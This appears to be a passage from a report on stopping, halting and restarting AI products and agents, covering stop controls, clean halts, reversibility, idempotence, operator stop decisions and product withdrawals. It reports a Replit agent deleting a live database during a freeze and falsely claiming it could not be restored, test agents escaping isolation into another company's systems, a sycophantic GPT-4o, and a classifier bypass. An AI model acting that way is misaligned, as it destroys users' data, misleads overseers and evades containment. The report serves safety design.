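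But most of the damage in the stranger's case came from the deleted files and surrendered privileges, not from stopping. If the agent had only paused, the owner would have lost some time. A stop command should therefore not be able to delete anything, change passwords or transfer control, and actions like these should always require proof of identity.

This suggests a rule that anyone may stop a product but only its owner may restart it. The rule resembles ISO 13850, which makes stopping easy and resetting deliberate. It also limits what a prankster can do, as long as the product stops in a safe state.

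The rule works less well online, because far more people can email an agent than can stand in a kitchen. If an agent obeyed a "stop" from any sender, a spammer could keep it stopped indefinitely. The owner of an email agent should instead name a few people who can stop it, and give them no other powers.

Letting only the owner restart a product is also a problem, because the owner may be the source of the danger. Suppose a woman's former partner still holds the account for the cameras in her home. She can switch them off, but under this rule he can turn them back on from anywhere. Under ISO 13850, a person resets the stop by releasing the device that triggered it, such as a button that latches when pressed, so somebody has to go to the machine. For products that can harm the people around them, being present is often a better condition for a restart than owning the account.

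| Product | Who may stop it | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Connected oven | Anyone in the kitchen, with a switch | Someone at the oven, after checking it |
| Indoor camera | Anyone in the room, with a switch or shutter | Someone in the room |
| AI thermostat | Anyone in the house, while basic frost protection stays on | Someone who lives there |
| Email agent | The owner and people the owner has named | The owner, after signing in |
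| Driverless taxi | Any passenger | The passenger after a change of mind, the operator after a hazard |

These restarts assume that the product itself is sound. If it has a defect that affects every customer, the decision belongs to the operator.

### Stopping a car from the back seat

A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot reach a brake pedal. Waymo gives its riders a "pull over" button on a screen in the car and in the phone app. When a rider presses it, the car looks for a suitable place to stop. This follows the principle that users need not consider the consequences of using a stop control. For example, a rider who feels sick on a fast road should not have to work out whether the shoulder is wide enough.

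This design is weak because the same driving software has to carry out the request. If a rider presses the button because the car is driving toward a flooded road, the software that failed to detect the water also chooses where to stop. A second control that stops the car in its lane would cover this case, but a frightened rider might use it on a motorway and cause a collision. Connecting the rider to remote staff who can order an immediate stop is a reasonable compromise, although the emergency line in Wuhan kept disconnecting when riders needed it.

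The car also has to confirm the request at once. The passengers who climbed out of the train at Holland Park had pulled a working alarm, but nobody told them it had worked. A message that the car will stop in about 40 seconds, with a countdown, would give a rider less reason to open the door in traffic.

### Saying "stop" aloud

Voice is the natural way to stop a home robot, or to stop a product while cooking with wet hands, and guests can use it too. But a spoken command often depends on a microphone, a wake word such as the product's name, an internet connection and speech recognition software. If any of these fails, the product keeps running.

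Designers can shorten this chain by having the device itself recognize a few stop words, without a wake word or a connection. A word on television will then sometimes halt it, but that is a minor nuisance for a vacuum cleaner, so the device should err toward stopping, provided that it stops safely. It should also stop when a stranger shouts one of these words, without checking whose voice it is, because the stranger may be the person it is hurting. Some people cannot speak clearly, and smoke or panic can keep anyone from speaking, so a device that can hurt people also needs a physical control.

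### Switches that keep AI features off

Some people want to stop an AI feature permanently because they do not trust it or have no use for it. In February 2026, Mozilla added a switch for this to version 148 of its Firefox browser. The switch blocks the browser's current generative AI features and any that Mozilla adds later. Users can also control features individually, including translation, link previews and the sidebar chatbot.

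Mozilla's setting does not need to be red or within reach, because nobody uses it in an emergency. The requirement that a stop stay in force matters more. Users who turn off features one by one have to check for new ones after every update. Mozilla's setting also covers future features, so its users do not have to check, but the company has to decide whether each new feature counts as generative AI.

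The user should also be able to tell whether "off" stops the feature or only hides its button. A hidden assistant could still be reading every page to prepare its suggestions. An email company could show the difference by listing when each AI feature last had access to the inbox.

### Testing a stop

OpenClaw's developers use automated tests to check that the program treats "stop openclaw!!!" as a stop command but not "hello". These tests catch errors in the list of stop phrases, but they do not show that the agent stops deleting emails when it receives a stop command. To check that, testers have to start a real task on a copy of an inbox, send the command partway through, and count the actions the agent takes afterward.

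The number of emails lost depends on how fast the agent works. If it trashes 50 emails with each command and issues a command every five seconds, it trashes at most 50 when the stop takes effect before the next command, but 600 when the user has to run for a minute to another room to stop it.

To check that a stop is out-of-band, testers can replace the model with a simple program that keeps requesting deletions whatever messages it receives. If the stop still ends the task, it does not depend on the model. They should then try a start command, which should have no effect before a reset, and restart the computer to see whether the task resumes.

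Test conditions matter as much as the number of trials. Yue's agent worked well for weeks because her test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Testers should use inboxes as large as real ones and send the stop command at difficult moments, such as during compaction, when the network is failing, or when several messages are already waiting.

A clean test record is also weak evidence that a stop is reliable unless it covers many trials. If a stop fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A stop that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 trials in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with about 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 clean trials. An email company can run these overnight, but a robot maker cannot easily do so with a machine that may fall over. This is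 another reason to give robots a simple mechanical stop that engineers can also check by inspection.

The last part of the test needs people who have never seen the control. Testers could give them a phone, let an agent start clearing a practice inbox, and ask them to stop it without telling them how. Testers could then use the phrases people type to work out what the program has to recognize, and the time they take to judge whether they need a button instead.

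## Stopping an AI agent part-way through a task

Even a stop control that passes every test does not undo what the agent did before the stop took effect. If someone halts an agent that is sorting their photos, the files it has already moved stay where it put them. Reversing or offsetting earlier actions often depends on someone outside the product, such as an airline or the recipient of an email.

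The Singapore Consensus calls for interruptibility, meaning that human operators should be able to "pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. Developers should also offer milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing the agent down or isolating it. Whoever controls the agent's environment is responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. That responsibility is reasonable for an agent that edits files on a company's own servers, but no operator can promise to reverse every action.

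### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if someone can restore exactly what was there before. Moving a file to another folder is usually reversible. A compensable action can be offset at a known cost, as when a traveler cancels a paid booking and gets a refund minus a fee. An action is irreversible if its effects can't be undone or adequately offset. Sending a message is irreversible once someone has read it, even if the app lets the sender delete it.

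In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) add two classes: actions that change nothing and actions that are hard to recover from without outside help. For exact restoration, they require that someone has a full record of the earlier state, that the user or agent already has the power to restore it, and that nobody outside has seen or acted on the change.

They labeled 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labeled 115 irreversible and only 31 fully restorable. These labels are drafts made with AI help. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, also with AI help, and 75 of those ratings matched the labels while 67 were more serious. The figures are counts of tools, not of how often agents use them, so they do not show that most of an agent's actions are irreversible.

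The same action can also be reversible for one user and not for another. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a web page, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. Firefox and Chromium (the software behind Chrome) restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text typed in an editor with formatting.

Restoring an earlier state can erase work done since then. Suppose an agent wrongly edits a shared document at 2:00 and a colleague adds a paragraph at 2:10. Restoring the 1:59 copy removes both changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A more selective method removed only the agent's edit if the later edit was in a separate paragraph. If both edits had changed the same line, it left the file for a person to resolve.

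### The steps of a clean halt

A clean halt leaves nothing running and tells the user where things stand. The agent program should carry it out in this order:

1. Accept no new actions from the model or from any helper agents it has started.
2. Finish or cancel the actions in progress, and check with each outside service which of these happened.
3. Cancel scheduled jobs and shut down the helper agents.
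4. Withdraw the agent's access to the user's accounts.
5. Record the final state of the task.
6. Tell the user what the agent did and did not do.

If the program cancels scheduled jobs while the model can still make requests, the model may schedule new ones. If the program withdraws account access too early, it can no longer check with the airline whether a payment went through, or cancel an email waiting on the mail company's server. The program has to write the final record after these steps, or the record may list a payment as pending that later succeeds.

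The order should change if an attacker has taken control of the agent. In that case, the program should withdraw account access immediately, because another minute of access could do more harm than an unfinished booking. The user will have to check the booking by hand.

A power cut leaves no time for any of these steps, and Perez warns that it may also corrupt the logs. The program should therefore save a record of each action, preferably on another machine, before starting it and again when it ends. Somebody then needs to check any action that has a start record but no end record.

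### The Replit database deletion

The user also needs an accurate account of what the agent did, and the agent may not provide one. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from Replit, whose product lets people build software by describing it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

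Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable. The agent told Lemkin that it could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin later posted that "the rollback did work", as quoted by LatestLY. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* notes that the false claim delayed the recovery. It also lists significant data loss, but the loss seems to have been largely temporary, since Lemkin recovered the data.

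The freeze did not block the agent's commands. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects live data even if the model does not follow its instructions. Masad also announced better rollback and a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their live software.

Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim from the agent, but users should not have to do this. A product can list the available backups on its own screen. The report at the end of a halt should be based on the agent program's records and data from the outside services, not on the model's output.

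### Checkpoints, transactions and sagas

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that it can return to later. *AgentRewind* (2026), for example, restores both the agent's context and its environment, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the next one. But a checkpoint covers only what the system controls. If an agent booked a hotel today, restoring yesterday's copy of its memory removes its record of the booking but does not cancel it with the hotel.

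A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. When a bank moves money between two of its accounts, a failure halfway through leaves both balances unchanged. An agent usually cannot book a flight and a hotel this way, because the two companies keep separate records and neither will wait for the other's booking to finish before completing its own.

The saga pattern, which *POLAR* (2026) credits to Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), suits such tasks. A saga divides a long task into steps that take effect separately and pairs each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. SagaLLM, a system for AI agents, prepares these actions when it plans the task. *POLAR* also works out a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so a person can inspect it before giving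 approval.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and other state over time, calls rollback (restoring an earlier state) the rarest capability it examined. Ways to undo outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

### A flight without a hotel

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a weekend in Lisbon, and the agent plans four steps.

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
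|---|---|---|
| Book a flight for £180 | Cancel the flight | A £30 fee after the first 24 hours |
| Book a hotel for £240 | Cancel the hotel | A charge for late cancellation |
| Add the trip to the user's calendar | Delete the entry | Nothing |
| Tell a friend in Lisbon | Send a correction | Plans the friend has already changed |

The user presses stop after the agent books the flight but before it books the hotel. The agent program blocks the hotel request and confirms with the airline that the ticket exists. It then shuts down a helper agent that was comparing hotel prices, withdraws access to the user's card and records the booking number. Finally, it tells the user that the flight is booked and can be canceled for free until 3 p.m. tomorrow, and that the agent has not booked a hotel or told the friend.

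Suppose a user stops an agent after it has booked a flight but before it has booked a hotel. An ordinary saga, which undoes completed steps when a later one fails, would treat the unfinished trip as a failure and cancel the flight. This is right if the user stopped because the dates were wrong, but not if they wanted to choose the hotel themselves. The program cannot distinguish these cases, and canceling would be a new action after the user had told it to stop. It should offer to cancel the flight instead, and send a reminder before the free cancellation period ends.

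The order of the steps also affects how much of the agent's work remains in effect after a stop. The message to the friend comes last because nobody can take it back. The agent should check that a suitable room is available before it buys the flight. If the airline and hotel both allow free reservations, it can reserve the flight and room, then ask the user to approve the payments.

### When a step runs twice

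Suppose the stop arrives after the program has sent the booking request but before the airline replies. If the check with the airline also fails, the record contains a request but no result. When the user lets the agent continue, repeating the request could buy a second ticket, while skipping it could leave the user without one.

*Resume Means Resume* (2026) found a fault in CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents. When a workflow resumed after a step failed, it reran an earlier step that had already finished, contrary to the documentation. The saved state looked as if each step had run once, so if the repeated step had charged a customer's card, the workflow's records would not have shown the second charge.

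An idempotent action has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Setting an oven to 160 degrees is idempotent, but lowering it by 60 degrees is not, because doing so twice would take an oven from 220 degrees to 100. A booking becomes idempotent if the program attaches a unique identifier to the request and the airline stores that identifier with the result. If the airline receives the same identifier again, it returns the existing booking instead of making another.

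Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often agents recover harmfully without this protection. They examined recorded runs in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated shopping, email and payment apps, in which an agent's code had failed after some of its changes had taken effect. Of 143 such cases, 30 led to a harmful recovery. After weighting for how they chose the sample, they estimated the rate at 24.6 percent. In 20 of the 30, the agent repeated a change it had already made. In others, it emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the task, or ordered the wrong product. None of the 30 had been repaired by the end of the run.

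These agents were recovering from errors in their own code rather than from being stopped by a user, though either can leave a task half finished. Most of the cases came from 2024 models or one small open-weight model, so the rate may not apply to the best agents of late 2026.

Idempotence also depends on who supplies the identifier. In a 17-case pilot, Trofimov and Novikov asked the model to label its own operations. It gave repeated operations new identifiers, so the protection did not detectably reduce harm. They also considered deriving the identifier from the request's content. This would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but it would also have matched legitimate repeats, such as when an agent needs to put the same product in the cart again after the shop rejects an order.

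The agent program should assign an identifier to each step of an approved plan and keep it through any restart. "Book the outbound flight" would then have the same identifier on every attempt, while a second ticket for a companion would be a separate step with its own identifier. This prevents duplicate bookings but not a wrong first booking, so the program should also compare the result with what the user asked for.

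### Changing the task instead of ending it

A user who notices a mistake may prefer to correct the agent and let it carry on. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents handle changes during 165 website tasks, including shopping and finding places on a map. They interrupted six models about 60 percent of the way through to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail. After an added requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55 percent of tasks within 30 further actions, and the weakest completed about 23 percent.

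Newer models may do better, and some of the tasks may have been hard even without an interruption. The test also involved changed instructions, not orders to halt. Still, an agent that accepts a correction may not carry it out. For a task that spends money, it is safer to pause the agent and have it show a revised plan and get the user's approval before continuing.

Voice agents have a related problem because callers often interrupt them. An agent that then resumes at the wrong step could skip a confirmation or take a payment twice. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voice agents deal with the interruption, return to the right step and avoid repeating what the caller has already heard. How well the agents recovered varied widely between models and depended strongly on the type of interruption.

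### How much an agent does before it halts

The number of actions an agent completes before a halt is its action rate multiplied by the time the halt takes:

*actions completed = action rate × (time to notice + time to reach the control + time to take effect)*

Suppose an agent deletes two files a second. The user needs 60 seconds to notice the mistake and 30 to find the stop control, and the agent takes another 5 to stop. In those 95 seconds, the agent deletes 190 files. Five helper agents, each working at the same rate, would delete 950.

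Making the stop itself faster does little in this case. Khan and colleagues propose that operators guarantee a maximum time to halt, such as 200 milliseconds with 99.9 percent reliability. That would reduce the number of deleted files only from 190 to about 180, because the user still needs 90 seconds to notice the problem and reach the control. An alert after an unusual burst of deletions would probably help more.

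A rate limit reduces the damage in proportion to how much it slows the agent. At one deletion every five seconds, the agent would delete 19 files in the same 95 seconds, but clearing 1,000 files would take 83 minutes instead of about eight. A better compromise may be to let the agent work quickly but pause after the first 20 deletions so the user can check them. A cap on total deletions also limits the damage when nobody is watching.

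Delayed deletion makes deletions reversible without reducing their number. If deleted files stay in a trash folder for 30 days, the user can restore all 190. Similarly, if every email waits two minutes before it is sent, a stop that takes effect after 95 seconds prevents any from going out, provided that it also cancels the waiting emails.

The program can ask for confirmation before taking an action that nobody can reverse or delay. The user then has to read the request but doesn't have to notice a mistake in time. Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval rule to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs by an early-2025 model. The rule covered compensable as well as irreversible actions and would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a request.

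People who see many approval requests start approving them without reading, which the Singapore Consensus calls approval fatigue. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme allows a pre-approved budget for compensable actions. An AI travel agent could then make bookings with cancellation fees of up to £50 without asking, and ask only before buying non-refundable tickets.

### The portfolio that no halt can restore

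In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations. If the client has 30 holdings and the agent sells two a second, it sells them all in 15 seconds. A client who takes a minute to notice will press stop too late to save any of them, even if the agent halts instantly.

Buying the investments back does not restore the earlier position. Perez describes unwinding completed trades as slow, costly and incomplete. If the agent sells shares for £60,000 and the price rises 3 percent before the client can buy them back, the same shares cost £1,800 more, plus any fees and tax. Nobody knows the new price in advance, so the sale also fails Waghmare and Sufi's test for a compensable action, which requires a bounded and knowable cost.

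The protection has to be in place before the first trade. If the brokerage lets the agent sell no more than 5 percent of the portfolio a day, the client still has at least 95 percent of it after reading the first confirmations. This limit could cost the client money in a falling market if they want to sell everything, so they need a way to lift it that the agent cannot use.

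## When an operator should stop a product and when it may restart it

A brokerage customer can stop their own agent, but only the operator can stop it for all customers. The operator often has to decide before anyone knows the cause of the problem, and wrongly stopping the product or wrongly leaving it running affects every user at once.

### Grounds for stopping

A trigger is the evidence or event that someone takes to justify a stop. It works best when two people would agree on whether it has occurred. For example, "two reports of a wrong medicine dose in one day" leaves very little room for argument, unlike "serious safety concerns."

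| Ground | Example of a trigger | What can happen if the operator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to people | Two users report that a medicine app gave them a wrong dose | Somebody takes the dose |
| Operation outside tested conditions | A talking toy tested with ten-year-olds becomes popular with toddlers | The toy behaves in ways the tests did not predict |
| Loss of monitoring | An email company stops receiving records of what its agents send | A fault runs all night without anyone noticing |
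| Compromise by an attacker | Home cameras start sending video to an unknown address | The attacker reaches more homes |
| Many small harms adding up | A chatbot encourages millions of users in slightly worse decisions | The total grows while each case looks trivial |
| A legal order | A regulator suspends the product's permit | The operator breaks the law |

Losing monitoring can justify restricting a product, but the loss is easy to dismiss because nothing appears to be wrong. Suppose an email company normally catches a faulty agent within ten minutes. If its records fail for eight hours overnight, a fault could do 48 times as much damage before anyone sees it. The company can switch its agents to suggestion-only mode until the records return, even if it has no evidence that an agent has failed.

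When an attacker is involved, the operator should act without waiting to find out who it is. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Small harms are the hardest to detect. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If a flattering model led one in 100,000 of them into a seriously harmful decision, 5,000 people a week would be affected. The operator could hardly detect this from individual complaints, since people also make bad decisions without a chatbot. It has to look for such harm deliberately, for example by testing how often the model endorses a dangerous plan. Often only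 the operator can act early. Perez considers courts and agencies poorly suited to small harms spread over many victims, because they are slow and depend on someone coming forward.

An operator loses money when it stops a product, so it has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in the product's favor. It helps to write down the triggers for a stop before launch, because a manager who wants to keep the product running then has to explain why an agreed trigger does not apply.

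### Weighing a stop against its cost

Except when the law requires a stop, the operator can compare what it would prevent with what it would cost. Stopping is justified when

*p × H > C*

where *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *H* is the harm that stopping would avoid if it is, and *C* is the cost of stopping, including any harm the stop causes. The same condition can be written as *p > C/H*. If the harm avoided is 100 times the cost, a suspicion of just over 1 percent is enough. This is the trade-off in Chow's rule, applied to a whole product instead of a single answer.

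*H* covers only harm that the stop would prevent. It excludes harm from emails an agent has already sent and harm that would happen anyway because people can get the same thing elsewhere. *C* applies whether or not the fault turns out to be real. A company will be tempted to include its lost revenue in *C* and weigh it equally with injuries, so it should at least list the two separately.

A stop can do more harm than the original danger. In July 2013, a fire broke out in a locomotive parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the oil train without its air brakes. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed, which left no engine running to supply air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people, Perez writes.

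A stop can also continue to harm people after it ends. The US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A court blocked the first suspension, faulting the government for treating every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. An operator who halts a whole product over a fault in one feature similarly treats every feature as if it were as dangerous as the faulty one.

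One weakness of the rule is that nobody knows *p* or *H* precisely. Someone who claims a product could cause a catastrophe can make *H* so large that almost any suspicion justifies a stop. Ignoring such claims would be reckless, but an operator can ask for evidence that this product adds to the danger. For ordinary faults, rough estimates are often enough, because a wide range of them leads to the same decision.

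### Halting a feature but not the product

Suppose an app reminds two million people to take their medicines. It also has a label reader, which tells users the dose from a photo of the packet. Two users report that the label reader told them to take ten times the printed dose. The photos may have been blurred, so the engineers put the chance of a real fault at 20 percent. They need two days to find out.

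If the fault is real, they expect it to lead 50 people to take a dangerous dose in those two days. Without the label reader, people will read the packets themselves, and one of them will probably make an equally serious mistake. Without the reminders, about 40 people would be harmed as seriously by missing doses they depend on.

| Decision | Cases of harm avoided if the fault is real | Average avoided at a 20% chance | Cases of harm caused by stopping | Lowest chance of a fault that justifies it |
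|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the label reader | 50 | 10 | 1 | 2% |
| Halt the whole app | 50 | 10 | 41 | 82% |

Stopping the label reader is clearly right, and would still be right if the engineers' estimate of the chance of a fault were several times too high. Stopping the whole app would avoid the same ten cases on average but cause 41.

An operator has to apply the rule separately to each extension of a stop. If the engineers became certain of the fault, halting the label reader alone would avoid 50 cases and cause one. Halting the reminders as well would avoid no more cases and harm another 40 people. Halting the whole app would therefore be a mistake, even though it would pass the rule if judged as one step, with 50 cases avoided and 41 caused.

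If a medication app's reminders take their doses from scanned labels, a fault in the label reader may cause the app to repeat a wrong dose every morning. The app could then keep reminding people to take their medicine but leave out the amount and tell them to check the packet.

The engineers may want to gather evidence for six more hours before they act. On these figures, waiting would lead to 1.25 cases of harm on average, while switching off the label reader for those six hours would lead to about 0.125. They should switch it off first and investigate afterward, which is possible only if the designers gave the feature its own switch.

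### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Most AI systems whose failures reach the news keep running. The most detailed evidence comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, cited earlier on missing stop controls. He used the database as of May 2026, set aside 80 incidents to develop his questions, and studied the other 1,400.

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify every incident from the same reports. The classifications covered whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez decided some of the disagreements himself and settled the rest by rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

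In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stopped in the following ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organization's own decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

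The "kill switch" of public debate was therefore the rarest kind of stop, at 13 percent. The 80 percent of cases without a recorded stop include some in which the company later withdrew the product, because Perez does not count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot in a Silicon Valley mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of use within days, but Perez records no stop.

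In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but not available. The legal or institutional authority to make or compel a stop was missing in 506 of those, and the technology was missing in 126. Missing technology was the more common reason in cases of physical harm (51 cases, compared with 13 for missing authority) and in cases involving agents (30 compared with 5). Of the 51 physical-harm cases where the technology was missing, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly through self-harm or medical advice.

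A company that makes robots or agents should therefore probably focus on building a cut-off that works. The operator of an image generator can usually switch it off already, so deciding who has to act on a complaint matters more.

These results come from a database that contains only reported incidents, and a stop that works before anyone gets hurt rarely makes the news. The two models also agreed less than one would like, choosing the same answer about what had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents and about feasibility in 60 percent. Corrected for chance, their agreement scores were 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases in which the models had agreed, and changed five.

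The finding about authority is the most fragile, because it depends on how one classifies deepfakes. Perez instructed Claude to classify harm from AI-generated content spread on platforms as a lack of authority, on the ground that the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove it. Someone else might say the main thing missing was a reliable way to detect it. Claude cited this convention in 331 of the 506 cases where it found authority missing. If all 331 were reclassified as lacking technology instead, technology would be missing in 457 cases and authority in only 175. That is an extreme test, since some of those cases might count as legal gaps anyway. In a milder test, Perez reclassified 78 cases, and authority was still missing in 68 percent. The results for physical harm and agents rest on small numbers but depend much less on deepfakes.

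### Five withdrawals compared

Companies have withdrawn AI products and features in quite different ways.

| Product | Trigger | What stopped | How quickly | What users still had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay (2016) | Racist and antisemitic posts | The whole chatbot | Within a day | Nothing in its place |
| Google's Gemini (2024) | Complaints about inaccurate images | Images of people | About three weeks after launch | The rest of the app |
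| Apple's news summaries (2025) | Repeated errors and outside pressure | Summaries for news and entertainment apps | After weeks of criticism | The original alerts and other summaries |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update (2025) | User feedback and internal signals | One version of the model | Rollback began four days after the rollout started | The previous version |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | A government order | Both models, for everyone | Within about five hours of the order | Anthropic's other models |

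Google and Apple could keep most of their products running because the fault affected a category they could switch off. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk had attacked the way Gemini depicted the race of historical figures. Google's explanation, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), was that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google paused the generation of images of people and left the rest of Gemini running.

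BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple's summaries seemed to come from news organizations' own apps. This made them more misleading, because readers could blame a newspaper for Apple's mistake. Apple turned the summaries off for news and entertainment in a software update. It put the remaining summaries in italics and added a warning about errors, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). An update presumably doesn't stop a feature for people who haven't installed it, so a company that expects to need to stop a feature should be able to switch it off remotely.

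OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a GPT-4o update validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

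Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy. User approval is a poor trigger for stopping a sycophantic model because people often like being agreed with, so the model can become more harmful while its ratings rise. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behavior problems even when user ratings look good.

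Changing the system prompt was a repair to a running product, which is sometimes better than stopping it. Perez cites a US recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The recall was a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and no car had to leave the road. Such a repair makes sense if it takes effect quickly and the remaining harm is tolerable in the meantime. In the medicine app, a warning to check the packet could go out within minutes, but some people would ignore it, so the operator should still turn off the label reader.

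Anyone could take a screenshot of Tay's posts, Gemini's pictures or Apple's false headlines and share it. Wrong dosage advice in a private conversation is more dangerous and much less visible. An operator that waits for public criticism will therefore tend to stop a product sooner for an embarrassing fault than for a dangerous one.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The Fable 5 case is the clearest example of a dispute over whether a trigger justified a stop. Soon after Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, Amazon researchers found prompts that got around its cybersecurity classifiers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on June 11, according to media reports summarized by Nolan (2026).

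Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off foreign nationals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

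The government argued that hostile actors could bypass the model's safeguards and use it for attacks. Reports also mentioned concern about unauthorized Chinese access. Officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to honor a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the matter seriously. But the government never published a specific finding.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws. The company knew of no resulting harm. It wrote that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe products, but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts.

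Later tests supported Anthropic on the technical question. Anthropic reports that three less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

This directly affects *H*, because withdrawing Fable avoids hardly any harm if an attacker can get the same result from another model, however dangerous that result may be. But the stop clearly disrupted users. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the loss of the model "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters.

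The government did not have those tests on June 12, and it may have had intelligence it could not publish. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the evidence very weak and pointed out that the supposed bypass amounted to asking the model to "fix this code". He still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked, because a government that asserts an emergency deserves some deference.

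That position is reasonable for a stop of a few days, because an official warning is evidence of danger and a company can restore a model once it has checked. It becomes less reasonable as the stop goes on, because comparing Fable with other models does not take weeks. If companies defer to officials who give no reasons, officials could also use withdrawals against a company they dislike.

The stop was also wider than the order required, because an operator can stop only the groups and features it can separate from the rest. Anthropic could in principle have diverted all requests involving software flaws to the weaker model, but the order covered all use by foreign nationals, and the reported technique was a way around that diversion.

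Anthropic is drafting a common scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first measure. The scale would give governments and companies common terms for debating when a bypass should trigger a stop, although the companies are writing the standard for judging their own products.

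### Restarting is a separate decision

An operator needs different evidence to restart a product than to stop it, because a halted product generates no new complaints. A week without complaints therefore does not suggest that the fault is gone. Before restarting, the operator should find the cause, test the fix, and have a named person make the decision. The operator should then bring the product back in stages.

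Aviation has the most experience with stopping and restarting products. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, and the United States followed two days later, before anyone had established the cause. According to Perez, returning the 737 MAX to service required new software, new pilot training, a regulatory review, and corrective work on each aircraft before it flew. The Boeing 787 was grounded in 2013 after two battery incidents, and airlines could resume flights once they had modified the battery system by an approved method.

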